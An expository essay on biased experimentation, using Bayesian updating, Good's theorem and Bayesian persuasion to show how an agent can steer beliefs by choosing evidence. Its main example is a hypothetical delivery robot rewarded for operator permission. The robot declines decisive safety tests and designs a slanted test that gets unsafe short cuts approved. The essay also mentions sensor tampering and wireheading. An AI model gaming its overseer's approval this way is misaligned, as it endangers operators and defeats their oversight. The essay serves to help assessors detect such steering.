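# Biased Experimentation: How an Agent Can Steer Its Own Beliefs by Choosing Its Evidence

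## What biased experimentation is

Biased experimentation means choosing which evidence to gather for the belief it is likely to produce rather than for what it would reveal. Philosophers know the problem from everyday self-deception, and AI researchers meet it wherever a learning system picks its own data. In a standard example, someone badly wants to believe that their colleagues like them. They talk mostly to friends, who would think well of them if anyone did, and avoid the comment threads where the harsh remarks are. They mishear nobody, and after each conversation they become more confident only by as much as the words warrant. The example raises the question of whether they still steered their own belief by choosing what to hear.

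Salow, in *The Externalist’s Guide to Fishing for Compliments*, uses the case to argue against Derek Parfit, who thought such steering fairly easy. In Parfit's example, a person trying to believe in God might read books by believers and avoid books by atheists. Salow replies that a reader who knows how they chose the book has to allow for the choice. Anyone who opens a creationist book expects to find facts in it that seem to count against evolution. If those facts turn out to be weaker evidence than the reader expected, the book supports evolution. Philosophers still dispute whether anyone can knowingly steer a belief, but the core of Salow's reply is a short argument from probability theory.

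### Agents, models and experiments

An agent is anything that chooses actions for the sake of their results. Agents are usually described formally using reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from a score. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a loop in which the agent sends out an action and the environment sends back an observation and a reward. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines the reward as a single number that indicates how well the agent is doing. The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over time.

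An agent's model of the world is whatever it uses to predict how its environment will behave, including what would follow from actions it has not taken. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers apply the term "world model" to video generators and learned simulators as well as to plain predictive models. Here, a model is a set of hypotheses about the world, with a degree of confidence in each.

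Some agents have no explicit model, and the textbook treats one as optional, but this doesn't rule out biased experimentation. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent that performs well enough across a sufficiently varied set of goals must have learned an accurate predictive model, whether or not its designers built one in. The proof requires varied goals and an environment the agent can observe in full, so it doesn't cover a robot that has one errand and a hidden fact to find out.

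An experiment is any action that an agent takes partly for the observation it yields. Examples include a laboratory trial, a question to a colleague, a web search and a drive down an unfamiliar road. The probability of each result under each hypothesis is all that matters about an experiment when updating beliefs. Two different actions with the same probabilities therefore count as the same experiment.

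The probability that an agent gives to a hypothesis is its credence, a number from 0 to 1. The credence before an observation is the prior and the credence after it is the posterior. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* breaks the step from one to the other into simple operations: drop every possibility that the evidence rules out to zero, then scale up the remaining ones by a common factor until they sum to 1. Bayes' rule does this in one line. For a hypothesis H and a result E,

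P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E)

The agent's credence in H rises from the prior P(H) if H made the result more likely than the agent expected overall, and falls if H made it less likely. The divisor P(E) is that overall expectation, averaged over H being true and H being false. "Correct updating" means only revising credences this way, and an agent that always does so is a Bayesian.

### Conservation of expected evidence

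Suppose an experiment has two possible results, E and not-E. If H is true, it is true together with one of them and never with both, so

P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not-E)

The chance that H and E both hold is the chance of E times the chance of H given E. Writing both terms that way gives

P(H) = P(H given E) × P(E) + P(H given not-E) × P(not-E)

The left side is the prior. The right side is the sum of the two posteriors the agent might reach, each weighted by the probability it assigns to reaching that posterior. So a Bayesian's posterior, averaged over the results it expects, equals its prior. *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (Yudkowsky, 2007) gave the theorem its name. The derivation doesn't depend on which experiment the agent chose, and an experiment with more possible results only adds terms to the sum.

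Under the theorem, an agent cannot consistently expect to become more confident. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the witch trials that Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of the condemned, described in 1631. A wicked life counted as proof of guilt, and so did a virtuous one, because witches were said to pretend to virtue. Fear in prison counted as proof, and so did calm. Each inference might sound reasonable alone, but the two inferences in each pair cannot both be valid, because if both results raise the credence, their average is above the prior instead of equal to it.

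The theorem says that an agent cannot expect its credence to change on average, but the agent can still be almost certain that its credence will rise, provided that the rise is small and the unlikely alternative is a large fall. Demski (2019), in *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence*, gives the example of a universal law that someone already mostly believes. Most days bring no counterexample and the believer grows slightly surer, while a single counterexample would destroy the belief.

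Demski also warns that the alternative to observing a piece of evidence is often observing nothing, rather than observing its negation. In Salow's example, you ask a loyal friend who knows the truth to speak up if you are popular and to say nothing if you are not. The scheme is useless because you can then infer from your friend's silence that you are unpopular.

Suppose the worrier in the popularity puzzle starts with a credence of 0.5 that they are popular, and a friend would say something kind with probability 0.95 if the worrier is popular and 0.90 if not. A kind word then raises the credence to about 0.51, and its absence lowers it to about 0.33. The worrier has a 92.5% chance of the small rise and a 7.5% chance of the larger fall, so the expected credence is still 0.5. Asking only friends therefore does not raise the belief on average, as long as the worrier remembers that these were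 friends.

Salow calls an inquiry biased when the expected change in support for the claim is positive, and by that measure the conversation with the friend is unbiased. But the worrier may still be engaging in biased experimentation, which, as defined at the start, depends on why the agent chose the experiment. Salow notes how an agent can use an unbiased inquiry to pursue the support they want. Suppose a person cares only about having support of at least 0.9 for the claim that they are popular, so that 0.3 is no worse than 0.7, and 0.99 no better than 0.91. They can keep inquiring until their support first passes 0.9 and then stop. This plan improves their chance of getting what they want, even though the expected change in support may still be zero.

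### The robot and the short cut

A delivery robot faces the same kind of threshold. It must find out whether a short cut is safe, and it starts with credence 0.4 that it is. The two hypotheses differ only in the rain:

| Chance of an accident on one trip | If the short cut is safe | If the short cut is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Dry weather | 1% | 1% |
| Rain | 1% | 20% |

The operator lets the robot use the short cut once the robot's credence that it is safe reaches 0.8. Until then, the robot makes only test trips, and it decides when to make them. The robot gets a reward of 1 for having permission to use the short cut, while the operator bears the harm from accidents. The robot therefore has a belief-dependent payoff, a reward that depends on what the agent believes and not only on what is true.

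A dry test trip is worthless as evidence. Both hypotheses give an accident the same 1% chance, so the credence stays at 0.4 whatever happens, after one dry trip or a thousand. A rainy trip is a real test. If it passes without an accident, Bayes' rule gives

0.4 × 0.99 / (0.4 × 0.99 + 0.6 × 0.80) = 0.396 / 0.876, or about 0.45

and if there is an accident,

0.4 × 0.01 / (0.4 × 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.20) = 0.004 / 0.124, or about 0.03

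The robot expects a clean trip with probability 0.876 and an accident with probability 0.124. Weighting the two posteriors by these probabilities gives 0.396 + 0.004, which is 0.4 again. As in the theorem, a likely rise of about 0.05 balances an unlikely fall of about 0.37. Honest testing can reach the operator's threshold, but it takes a while. Starting from 0.4, eight clean rainy trips in a row raise the credence to just under 0.79, and a ninth raises it to about 0.82.

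The balance holds under the robot's own probabilities, which may not match the facts. An observer who knew that the short cut was unsafe would expect one rainy trip to lower the robot's credence to about 0.37 on average. An observer who knew it was safe would expect a rise to about 0.45. Good experiments tend to move a belief towards the truth, and the theorem implies only that the robot cannot tell beforehand which direction that will be.

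### Three neighbouring faults

Misreading evidence is the easiest thing to confuse with biased experimentation. Salow excludes it with an example in which the case for a claim is printed in a handsome font on good paper and the case against it in Comic Sans. The reader may well end up believing the claim, but the evidence they received has not changed. The economists Matthew Rabin and Joel Schrag formalize misreading in their model of confirmatory bias, which *The Perils of Overreaction* (2024) restates in a more general form. In the model, the agent reads a signal correctly with some probability and otherwise adopts the belief that a different signal would have justified. If there is any chance of such a mistake, someone can offer the agent bets on which it loses on average. The robot would be misreading if it counted a clean dry trip as a clean rainy one and moved from 0.4 to 0.45.

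Selection neglect, or updating on a result without allowing for how it came to be gathered or kept, is a misreading of this sort. It often accompanies biased experimentation, because a slanted search works far better on someone who forgets the slant. Salow grants that selective reading may be quite effective on real people for this reason. Choosing evidence is still worth separating from handling it. Xiao and Yu (2026) do this in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* when they distinguish agents that never retrieve or open the counter-evidence from agents that open it and still answer wrongly.

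An agent can also tamper with its sensors. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, include this under inappropriate influence on the information that the reward function receives about the world. For example, a robot might tape over its collision detector. Its log would then show trips without collisions in any weather, and an operator who trusted the log would be wrong about what happened on the road. In biased experimentation, the detector works and the log is accurate. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent with one part that forms beliefs and another that pursues reward, and they worry that the reward-seeking part may learn to fool the belief-forming part. In a biased experimenter, the reward-seeking part can steer beliefs without any deception, by choosing what the belief-forming part observes.

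The remaining fault is changing the reward itself. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn their goal while already pursuing it. In its example, a child settles on a career by asking one parent. The answer fixes the child's goal, and the reward is 10 for banking and 1 for medicine. If both parents are sure to agree, the child learns something by asking either one. But if the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child learns nothing by asking, and picking a parent amounts to picking the goal. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process "unriggable" when no choice of actions shifts the expected goal. This condition has the same form as conservation of expected evidence, but a Bayesian with a question about a fixed fact satisfies conservation automatically, while a designer has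 to build unriggability in. The robot's question is about a fixed fact, because the short cut is safe or unsafe before the robot sets out and no choice of trips changes that. The reward for permission also stays at 1 throughout.

The remaining question is motive, and a record of one-sided searching does not settle it, because two agents might read the same newspaper every morning for different reasons. *The adaptive nature of confirmation bias* (2026) offers a rational explanation for an active form of the bias, in which a person choosing among newspapers selects the one that minimises the chance of ending up with the wrong hypothesis. In *On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds* (2025), the agent has a preferred belief and weighs the pleasure of confirming evidence against the mental effort of a large revision. When the confirming evidence also takes less effort to absorb, the agent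 never has a reason to look at the other side. That model assumes the direction of the evidence is already settled, which an experimenter cannot assume.

Anyone judging whether an agent formed its model honestly should therefore start with what the agent gains from the belief, then work out how far the agent can steer that belief while updating correctly, and when that limit fails. Next, they should check whether gaps in the data look like steering or ordinary under-exploration, what predictive accuracy can reveal, and how the agent chose where to look and treated unwelcome evidence. The last step is to arrange data collection so that the agent does not benefit from steering.

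## What the agent gains from holding a belief

The analysis starts with the payoff the agent would receive at each credence it might end up with, from 0 to 1. If we plot these payoffs as a curve, its height shows which beliefs the agent would enjoy having, and its curvature shows whether the agent has anything to gain by choosing its evidence.

Suppose an agent has a prior of 0.5 and an experiment will move it to either 0.2 or 0.8. The two results must be equally likely, because conservation of expected evidence requires the posteriors to average to the prior. The agent's expected payoff with the experiment is therefore the average of the curve's heights at 0.2 and 0.8, which is the height at 0.5 of a straight line drawn between those two points on the curve. Without the experiment, the agent's expected payoff is the height of the curve at 0.5. So the experiment raises the agent's expected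 payoff if the line is above the curve at 0.5 and lowers it if the line is below.

A convex curve, which sags like a bowl, lies below every such line, so an agent with a convex payoff welcomes free evidence. A concave curve, which arches like a dome, lies above every such line, and its owner would rather not look. If the curve is straight, the agent is indifferent. Jensen's inequality extends the argument to any number of results. For a convex payoff V,

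average of V(posterior) ≥ V(average posterior) = V(prior)

The first step is Jensen's inequality and the second is conservation of expected evidence. For a concave payoff the inequality points the other way.

When the payoff is a straight line, an agent can want to believe something without having a motive to steer its beliefs. Suppose the worrier's pleasure rises in exact proportion to their credence that their colleagues like them. They would love to have a credence of 0.99, but no selection of conversations raises their expected pleasure, so they have no reason to prefer friends to the comment thread. Salow's person who needs support of 0.9 does have a motive, because their payoff jumps at 0.9 and is flat elsewhere.

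An agent whose payoff is concave in its credence can do better by avoiding evidence. *The Zoo of Models of Deliberate Ignorance*, by Trimmer, McElreath and colleagues, surveys models in which people turn down free information, and uses Huntington's disease as an example. Suppose one of a woman's parents carries the mutation, so her credence that she has it is 50%, and a perfect test would move it to 0% or 100%. If her peace of mind is worth 1 at 0%, 0.8 at 50% and 0 at 100%, she gets 0.8 without the test and an average of 0.5 with it. She can therefore refuse the test without misjudging any probability. The survey distinguishes such Bayesian agents from agents in other models who simply pick whatever belief suits them, anywhere from 0% to 100%. The Bayesian can choose whether to stay at 50% or take the test, but not what the result will be.

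Real payoffs usually mix the two shapes. In a model of HIV testing that Trimmer and colleagues describe, the test has practical value because a positive result leads to treatment, and it also satisfies curiosity. But bad news draws attention to a belief that is unpleasant to think about. The person stays ignorant only if this unpleasantness outweighs the practical value plus the curiosity. An assessor who finds a reason for an agent to dislike evidence still has to weigh it against the ordinary ways the truth is useful to that agent.

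### Good's theorem

If an agent uses a belief only to choose an action, its expected payoff is a convex function of its credence. The expected payoff of each action is a straight line in the credence. The agent takes whichever action is best at its present credence, so its payoff follows the highest line at every point, and the upper edge of a set of straight lines is convex.

In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good published a theorem showing that an agent never does worse, in expectation, by making a free observation before it chooses. He was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less, if both were correctly calculated. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the idea further back, to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

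The proof compares an agent that acts now, and so must pick one action for all the results the observation might have had, with an agent that looks first and can pick the best action for each result. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to a government setting taxes. A single nationwide regime cannot bring in more total income than giving each state the regime that suits it best, because the tailored scheme does at least as well in every state. Torsell adds that the gain from looking first is strictly positive whenever no single action is best under every result.

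The conditions of the theorem matter more here than the proof:

- The observation must be free in money, time and missed opportunities.
- It must not affect any event on which the success of the agent's actions depends.
- The agent must update by Bayes' rule and then choose the action with the highest expected payoff, and it must know beforehand that it will.
- What an action is worth in a given state of the world must not depend on what the agent has learned.
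- The agent must be able to tell exactly what it has learned. Das (2023), in *The Value of Biased Information*, argues that free evidence can do harm when it cannot.

Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* gives a simple case where the fourth condition fails. You would rather read a crime novel than a biography because you like the suspense. Somebody offers you a free plot summary that would reveal the villain and leave you preferring the biography, so you sensibly decline. The summary wouldn't change the novel, but reading the novel would be worth less to you once you knew the ending. A belief-dependent payoff violates the same condition, so the theorem does not guarantee that an agent with such a payoff will want to look at the evidence.

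### The short cut under two payoffs

Suppose first that the delivery robot bore the cost of accidents itself and could choose freely whether to use the short cut. Using a safe short cut is worth 1 to it, using an unsafe one costs it 4, and staying on the old road is worth nothing. At credence p, using the short cut has the expected value

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 4 = 5p − 4

which is positive only when p is above 0.8. The robot's payoff curve is flat at zero up to 0.8 and then climbs to 1, a convex shape. At credence 0.85, roughly where ten clean rainy trips would leave it, acting at once is worth 0.85 − 0.60 = 0.25. A free decisive test, one that settles whether the short cut is safe, would let the robot use the short cut in the 85% of cases where it is safe and avoid it otherwise. Acting after the test is therefore worth 0.85.

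A weaker test, such as one more rainy trip, would also help if the trip itself carried no loss. The trip would end without an accident with probability 0.96, which would raise the credence to about 0.88. An accident would lower it to about 0.22, and the robot would then stay on the old road. The expected payoff is 0.36, still better than 0.25.

The robot's actual reward is 1 for having permission, which the operator grants once the credence reaches 0.8. At 0.85, the robot already has permission. If the operator would withdraw it when the credence fell back below 0.8, refusing the decisive test has an expected reward of 1 and taking it has an expected reward of 0.85, so the robot refuses. Even the single rainy trip lowers the expected reward, because it carries a 4% chance of losing permission and cannot raise the reward above 1.

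At 0.4 the same robot wants a test. It has no permission to lose, and a decisive test gives it a 40% chance of gaining permission. (A decisive test is not the best experiment for such a payoff, as the next section works out.)

| Credence | Payoff | Without a test | After a free decisive test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Robot bears accident costs | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | Robot rewarded for permission | 0 | 0.4 |
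| 0.85 | Robot bears accident costs | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| 0.85 | Robot rewarded for permission | 1 | 0.85 |

At a belief of 0.4, the two payoffs are identical, so an assessor who offered the robot a decisive test and saw it accept eagerly would learn nothing about its motives. The payoffs differ only once the belief is where the robot wants it. If the operator stands to gain 1 or lose 4, as in the first calculation, the robot's refusal of the test at 0.85 protects 0.15 of its own expected reward and lowers the operator's expected payoff by 0.60.

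The step-shaped payoff also shows why an assessor has to judge the curve's bend over the whole range of beliefs that an experiment can reach. The robot's curve is flat near 0.4, and a single rainy trip, which moves its belief to 0.45 or 0.03, gains it nothing by itself. The trip is worth making only as the first of a series that might reach 0.8. When drawing the curve, an assessor should therefore account for what the agent can still do afterwards, including further tests.

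### When a fixed rule acts on the data

The robot's payoff has this shape because the operator's rule, not the robot, turns the credence into a decision. Iqbal and Rainforth (2026) analyse the general case in *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers*, where an experimenter chooses which data to collect and a rule that the experimenter cannot change determines what is done with them. The rule might be a regulator's significance test, a customer's standard of proof or a trained image classifier. It might also be one that the experimenter has already committed to, such as an analysis plan fixed before seeing the data.

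Iqbal and Rainforth judge a plan for collecting data by its usage risk, the loss that the experimenter expects when the rule picks the action. They split it in two:

usage risk = Bayes risk + incompatibility cost

The Bayes risk is the loss that would remain if an ideal decision-maker, with the experimenter's own beliefs and preferences, acted on the same data. The incompatibility cost is the extra loss from using the actual decision-maker's rule instead. Better data never raise the Bayes risk, by Good's argument, but they can raise the incompatibility cost. In one of the paper's simulations, an experimenter measured 16 candidates, such as drug compounds, for an overcautious decision-maker. The method that accounted for this caution raised the Bayes risk somewhat but cut the incompatibility cost by two thirds.

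Suppose the robot's loss is 1 when the operator refuses permission and 0 otherwise. An ideal decision-maker with the robot's preferences would grant permission whatever the data showed, so the Bayes risk is zero for every experiment. All of the robot's loss is therefore incompatibility cost, which is 0.6 for a decisive test at credence 0.4 and 0.15 for one at 0.85. The robot values the answer to its question only for its effect on the operator. For an operator with stakes of 1 and 4, the threshold of 0.8 is the one an ideal decision-maker would use, so the incompatibility cost is zero and more data can only help.

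The paper's central result is an exact version of the curvature test. For a rule that acts on the posterior, more information never hurts the experimenter if and only if the rule's expected loss is concave in the posterior. A loss is a negative payoff, so a concave loss is a convex payoff. "More information" is used here in the statistician David Blackwell's sense, in which one set of data is more informative than another if adding noise to the first could produce the second.

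One direction follows from Jensen's inequality again, because each posterior from the noisier data is an average of posteriors from the cleaner data. For the other direction, if the loss is not concave, some mixture of two beliefs has a lower loss than the two beliefs have on average. Iqbal and Rainforth construct an experiment that can tell the two beliefs apart and a blurred copy that cannot, and the experimenter does better with the blurred copy. For example, the robot at 0.85 loses nothing by staying there, but would lose 0.15 on average if a test sent it to 0 or 1.

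They also prove that no standard criterion for choosing experiments, with any loss function, reproduces such a preference. An agent that only wants to reduce its uncertainty, on any reasonable measure, never prefers the blurred copy. So if an agent strictly prefers the noisier of two tests that require the same resources, an assessor can rule out curiosity and the agent's wish to make good decisions for itself as explanations.

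In one simulation, a manufacturer inspects a lot, divided into 16 zones, before a sceptical consumer decides whether to accept it. The consumer thinks good lots are rarer than the manufacturer does, suspects four of the zones, and accepts only if at least 80% sure that the lot is good, the same approval threshold as in the robot's case. Iqbal and Rainforth trained a neural network to choose inspections that took this rule into account. It made 96% of its first five inspections in the four suspect zones, where the results would change the consumer's belief most. A network trained to reduce the manufacturer's own uncertainty made 15% there and stopped early, and the consumer then accepted fewer than 1% of the lots. Training with the rule reduced the loss to 0.265, compared with 0.414 for the best alternative.

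So a system can learn, from simulated reward alone, to choose evidence for its effect on a belief. This was fairly harmless here because the manufacturer's loss counted wrong decisions as well as destroyed goods. The method would work the same way with a loss that counted only rejections, which would put the manufacturer in the robot's position.

Uncertainty about the rule can reduce the problem. Iqbal and Rainforth show that when several rules might apply, and the data carry no information about which one will, the average of their loss curves can be concave even if none of the individual curves is. If the robot had thought every threshold between 0 and 1 equally likely, its chance of permission would equal its credence. Because that relationship is a straight line, the robot would have no stake in whether anyone ran the test.

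### Present selves and future selves

The fixed rule can also belong to the agent's own later self. People often expect their later selves to act in ways they now disapprove of, and they can influence those selves by controlling what they will know. *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device* (Carrillo and Mariotti, 2000) models a person deciding whether to consume a good that may harm their future welfare. The person doesn't know how harmful the good is but can find out at no cost. Their preferences are time-inconsistent, meaning that the trade-off they favour between immediate pleasure and later harm changes as the moment of choice approaches.

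Ignorance can help an agent, as a made-up example shows. Tomorrow you can have a pleasure worth 1 that will later do harm of either 1.5 or 3, each equally likely. Today you count the harm in full and want to abstain in either case, but tomorrow you will count only half of it. If you learn nothing, the expected harm is 2.25, which you will count tomorrow as about 1.1, so you will abstain. If you learn that the harm is 1.5, you will count it as 0.75 and indulge, which is a net loss of 0.5 by today's reckoning. The free information therefore gives today's self a one in two chance of losing 0.5 and no chance of gaining anything.

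In Carrillo and Mariotti's model, an agent's current self may rationally stop learning at certain beliefs if it cannot commit its later selves to a course of action. Carrillo and Mariotti prove that every equilibrium with such strategic ignorance leaves some selves better off and none worse off than the equilibrium with complete learning. An agent that avoids evidence may therefore be serving its own long-term interest, so an assessor should not take the avoidance as a sign of irrationality. The avoidance is still biased experimentation, because whether the agent stops depends on what it currently believes.

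An agent can sometimes manage its later self without withholding information from it. Kitano and Yanagita (2026), in *Acquiring irrelevant information as a commitment*, describe a voter who wants to judge a candidate on policy alone but expects to be swayed by scandal on election day. The voter could mute all news of scandals, but the later self may still come across more news from a feed that the present self cannot control, and the present self prepares for the worst that such news could do.

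Suppose electing a candidate with a good policy is worth 1, but the voter's later self would count a scandal as a loss of 2. A voter who has heard only that the policy is good may still reject the candidate if a hint of scandal turns up. Learning these irrelevant facts in advance leaves less room for a selective leak to change the vote. Kitano and Yanagita prove that whenever the scandal outweighs the good policy, every plan that is best in the worst case must reveal whether a good-policy candidate has a scandal. If a clean image is also enough to make the later self approve a bad policy, looking up only the scandals can be optimal.

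Whether the present self can safely withhold information depends on what the later self can find without help. Kitano and Yanagita (2026), in *An axiomatic model of robust Bayesian persuasion*, assume that nothing leaks when the present self provides no information. They have in mind a later self that checks a signal it has received, and so has nothing to check if it received none. That assumption does not fit a later self that searches on its own initiative, as most software agents with web access would.

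### Utilities computed from the agent's own model

An artificial agent's payoffs can also depend on its beliefs if its utility is calculated from its model of the environment. This idea began as a safety proposal to stop agents from manipulating their own rewards. In 1954 the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner wired rats so that pressing a bar sent current into the reward centre of the brain. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau later gave theoretical agents a "delusion box", which lets an agent change what it observes, including its reward, and showed that reinforcement learning agents choose to use it. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, argues that an agent can avoid this problem if its utility comes from its model of the environment instead of from a reward signal.

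The argument depends on the agent using its present model to evaluate an action before taking it. That model predicts that the delusion box would change the agent's observations but not the world, so using the box gains the agent nothing. Similarly, Hibbard says he does not start using methamphetamine because his model of the world predicts that he would stop caring about his health and his wife, and he cares about them now.

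This also protects against choosing evidence for the belief it will produce if the agent's utility is about the state of the world and the agent evaluates its plans with its present model. Such a robot, with a credence of 0.4, would predict that skipping the rainy trips leaves the short cut exactly as safe as before. It would value evidence only for improving its decisions, and Good's theorem would apply.

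The protection weakens if the designers compute the utility at each step from the agent's current model, because the agent's payoff then depends on its future beliefs. If the utility is an average over the hypotheses, weighted by credence, the payoff is linear in the credences, and an agent that updates correctly can't expect to gain by choosing its evidence selectively. But a designer might find it simpler to take the most probable hypothesis and score the world as if it were true. The payoff then jumps at a credence of 0.5. A robot that scored 1 for a safe short cut and had a credence of 0.55 that the short cut was safe would turn down a decisive test, just as the permission-seeking robot does at 0.85. Model-based utility therefore removes the reason to fake observations, but it can leave a reason to choose them selectively, depending on how the utility is computed from the model.

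Hibbard concedes that his proposal needs an accurate model, but he considers this a minor worry because agents with inaccurate models will fail in much simpler ways. He gives the example that if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while drying his hair. That reply works for errors the agent soon discovers. But a robot that stops testing at 0.85 has, by its own estimate, a 15% chance of being wrong about the rain, and it can drive the short cut in dry weather for years without finding out.

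## How far an honest updater can steer its own beliefs

An assessor who knows which beliefs would earn an agent reward can calculate the most the agent could gain by choosing its evidence, assuming it updates correctly on everything it sees. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, the economists Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) worked this out for two people, where one influences a second, perfectly rational person by choosing what the second learns. An agent that steers its own beliefs plays both roles, because it chooses the test and then has to believe the result.

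### The prosecutor and the judge

Their main example is a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants the right verdict, so she convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both start with a credence of 0.3 that the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor decides whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask the expert witnesses, but the law requires him to report whatever the investigation finds.

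If the prosecutor doesn't investigate, the judge acquits. If his investigation always reveals the truth, she convicts only the 30% of defendants who are guilty. He does best with an investigation that always incriminates a guilty defendant and incriminates an innocent one with probability 3/7. The overall chance of an incriminating result is 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6. Half of that comes from guilty defendants, so an incriminating result raises the judge's credence in guilt to exactly 0.5, and she convicts. She therefore convicts 60% of defendants, even though she knows that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

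The judge in this example updates correctly and accounts fully for the slant in the investigation. The plan works because she can only convict or acquit. When the investigation clears the defendant, her credence in his guilt falls from 0.3 to 0, which doesn't hurt the prosecutor because she would have acquitted at 0.3 anyway. When it incriminates the defendant, her credence rises just enough for her to convict. If it rose any further, the prosecutor could have won more convictions by letting the investigation incriminate a few more innocent people. The judge reaches the right verdict 70% of the time, the same as if she had acquitted everybody without an investigation.

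### Finding the best test

To find the prosecutor's best plan, Kamenica and Gentzkow stop thinking about subpoenas and forensic tests and describe each investigation by the posteriors it might produce and the chance of each. Conservation of expected evidence requires these posteriors to average to the prior. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this is the only requirement: for any spread of posteriors that averages to the prior, some test produces it. Their proof gives the recipe, which is Bayes' rule rearranged:

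P(result given H) = (posterior in H after that result) × P(result) / P(H)

The same formula with not-H in place of H gives the chance of each result if H is false. Under each hypothesis, the chances of the results add up to 1 because the posteriors average to the prior.

The agent can therefore choose a spread first and build the test afterwards. If a test leads to one of two beliefs, its expected payoff is the height, at the prior, of the straight line joining those two points on the payoff curve, so the best such test has the highest line there. Repeating this for every possible prior traces out the concave closure of the payoff curve, which is the lowest concave curve that never dips below it and has the shape of a string pulled tight over the top. The closure's height at the prior is the highest expected payoff that any test can give, so the agent can gain from testing only if the closure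 is above the payoff curve at that prior.

This carries over easily to a single agent. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that their problem is closely related to economic models of people who care about their own beliefs and choose what to find out. Their strongest assumption is that the sender cannot distort or conceal a result once it is in. When the sender and receiver are different people, meeting this assumption requires a disclosure law, a public registry of trials or a reputation worth protecting. An agent that sees and remembers its own results meets it without any of these.

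### The best test for the short cut

The permission-seeking robot gets a payoff of 0 if its credence is below 0.8 and a payoff of 1 if its credence is 0.8 or higher. A string stretched over this payoff curve rises in a straight line from 0 at credence 0 to 1 at credence 0.8, then stays level. The string's height at the robot's prior of 0.4 is 0.5, so a robot that could design any test it liked would win permission half the time.

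The string touches the payoff curve at 0 and at 0.8, so the best test leads to one of those two credences, each with probability 0.5. The recipe gives

P(pass given safe) = 0.8 × 0.5 / 0.4 = 1

P(pass given unsafe) = 0.2 × 0.5 / 0.6 = 1/6

So the test should pass every safe short cut and one in six unsafe ones. A pass raises the robot's credence that the short cut is safe to exactly 0.8, and a failure lowers it to 0. The robot gets permission with probability 0.5, compared with 0.4 under a decisive test. The extra 0.1 is the probability that the short cut is unsafe and passes anyway (0.6 × 1/6).

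The operator bears the loss from the 0.1 chance that a short cut is unsafe but still passes. If a safe short cut brings a gain of 1 and an unsafe one a loss of 4, a decisive test is worth 0.4 to the operator. The slanted test is worth 0.4 × 1 − 0.1 × 4 = 0, the same as no test at all. As with the judge, this happens even though the credence of 0.8 after a pass is correct, since four out of five short cuts that pass are safe.

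An assessor can use this pair of tests to tell apart two motives that look alike when the robot is offered only the decisive test. Suppose both tests are free and the robot may run only one. A robot that bears the losses from accidents expects 0.4 from the decisive test and 0 from the slanted one, so it picks the decisive test. The permission-seeker expects 0.4 and 0.5, so it picks the slanted test. The slanted test is a less informative version of the decisive one, since anyone could reproduce it by running the decisive test and reporting one failure in six as a pass. Based on Iqbal and Rainforth's analysis, an assessor would look for a strict preference for the less informative test.

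The same calculation shows what the operator's threshold can do. From a prior p below a threshold q, the best the robot can do is a chance of p/q of winning permission, and under that test the overall chance of permission for an unsafe short cut is p(1 − q)/q. Here is how the choice of threshold works out for a prior of 0.4:

| Threshold | Best chance of permission | Chance that it goes to an unsafe short cut |
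|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.02 |

### Repeating tests and stopping when ahead

The robot cannot beat 0.5 by testing again whenever a test goes badly. If it uses the best test, a failure leaves its credence at 0, and no later result can raise it. A gentler test can leave the credence above 0 after a failure, but the next test then starts from a lower credence. Azrieli and Das (2025), in *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, point out that for a Bayesian a single test can replace any sequence of tests, even one in which each choice depends on the earlier results. The single test produces the same distribution of final posteriors and so the same expected payoff.

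An agent whose individual tests are weak can sometimes achieve with a sequence of tests what no single one could. Ni, Shen and Tang (2023), in *Sequential Persuasion Using Limited Experiments*, show this for a persuader who can use only certain experiments but may run as many of them as they like. A sequence can at best match the concave closure for unrestricted tests. Ni and colleagues also prove that if a best plan exists, there is one in which the next experiment depends only on the current belief.

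The robot is in this position if all it can do is drive. One rainy trip cannot take its credence from 0.4 to 0.8. Suppose it keeps making rainy trips until its credence reaches 0.8, however long that takes. Nine clean trips in a row are enough, and each accident sets it back by about fourteen clean trips. If the short cut is safe, the robot is certain to reach 0.8 eventually. If the short cut is unsafe, it reaches 0.8 with a probability of about 0.15, usually through a lucky run at the start. Its overall chance of permission is therefore about 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.15, or 0.49. This is slightly below 0.5 because trips come in whole numbers, so the credence overshoots the threshold and lands at about 0.82.

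A bound that the French mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939 covers all such plans at once. Applied to beliefs, Ville's inequality implies that an agent with prior p has a chance of at most p/q of ever reaching a credence of q. To see why, suppose the agent stops as soon as it reaches q, or after some fixed number of tests if it hasn't reached q by then. Its final credence must average p. The runs that reached q contribute at least q times their probability to this average, and the other runs contribute at least 0. So

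q × P(reaching q) ≤ p

The bound doesn't depend on the number of tests, so the agent gains nothing by allowing itself more. For the robot, the bound is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, which equals the height of the concave closure. In Salow's example, a person who starts with support of 0.5 for their own popularity and wants 0.9 has at most a 56% chance of getting it.

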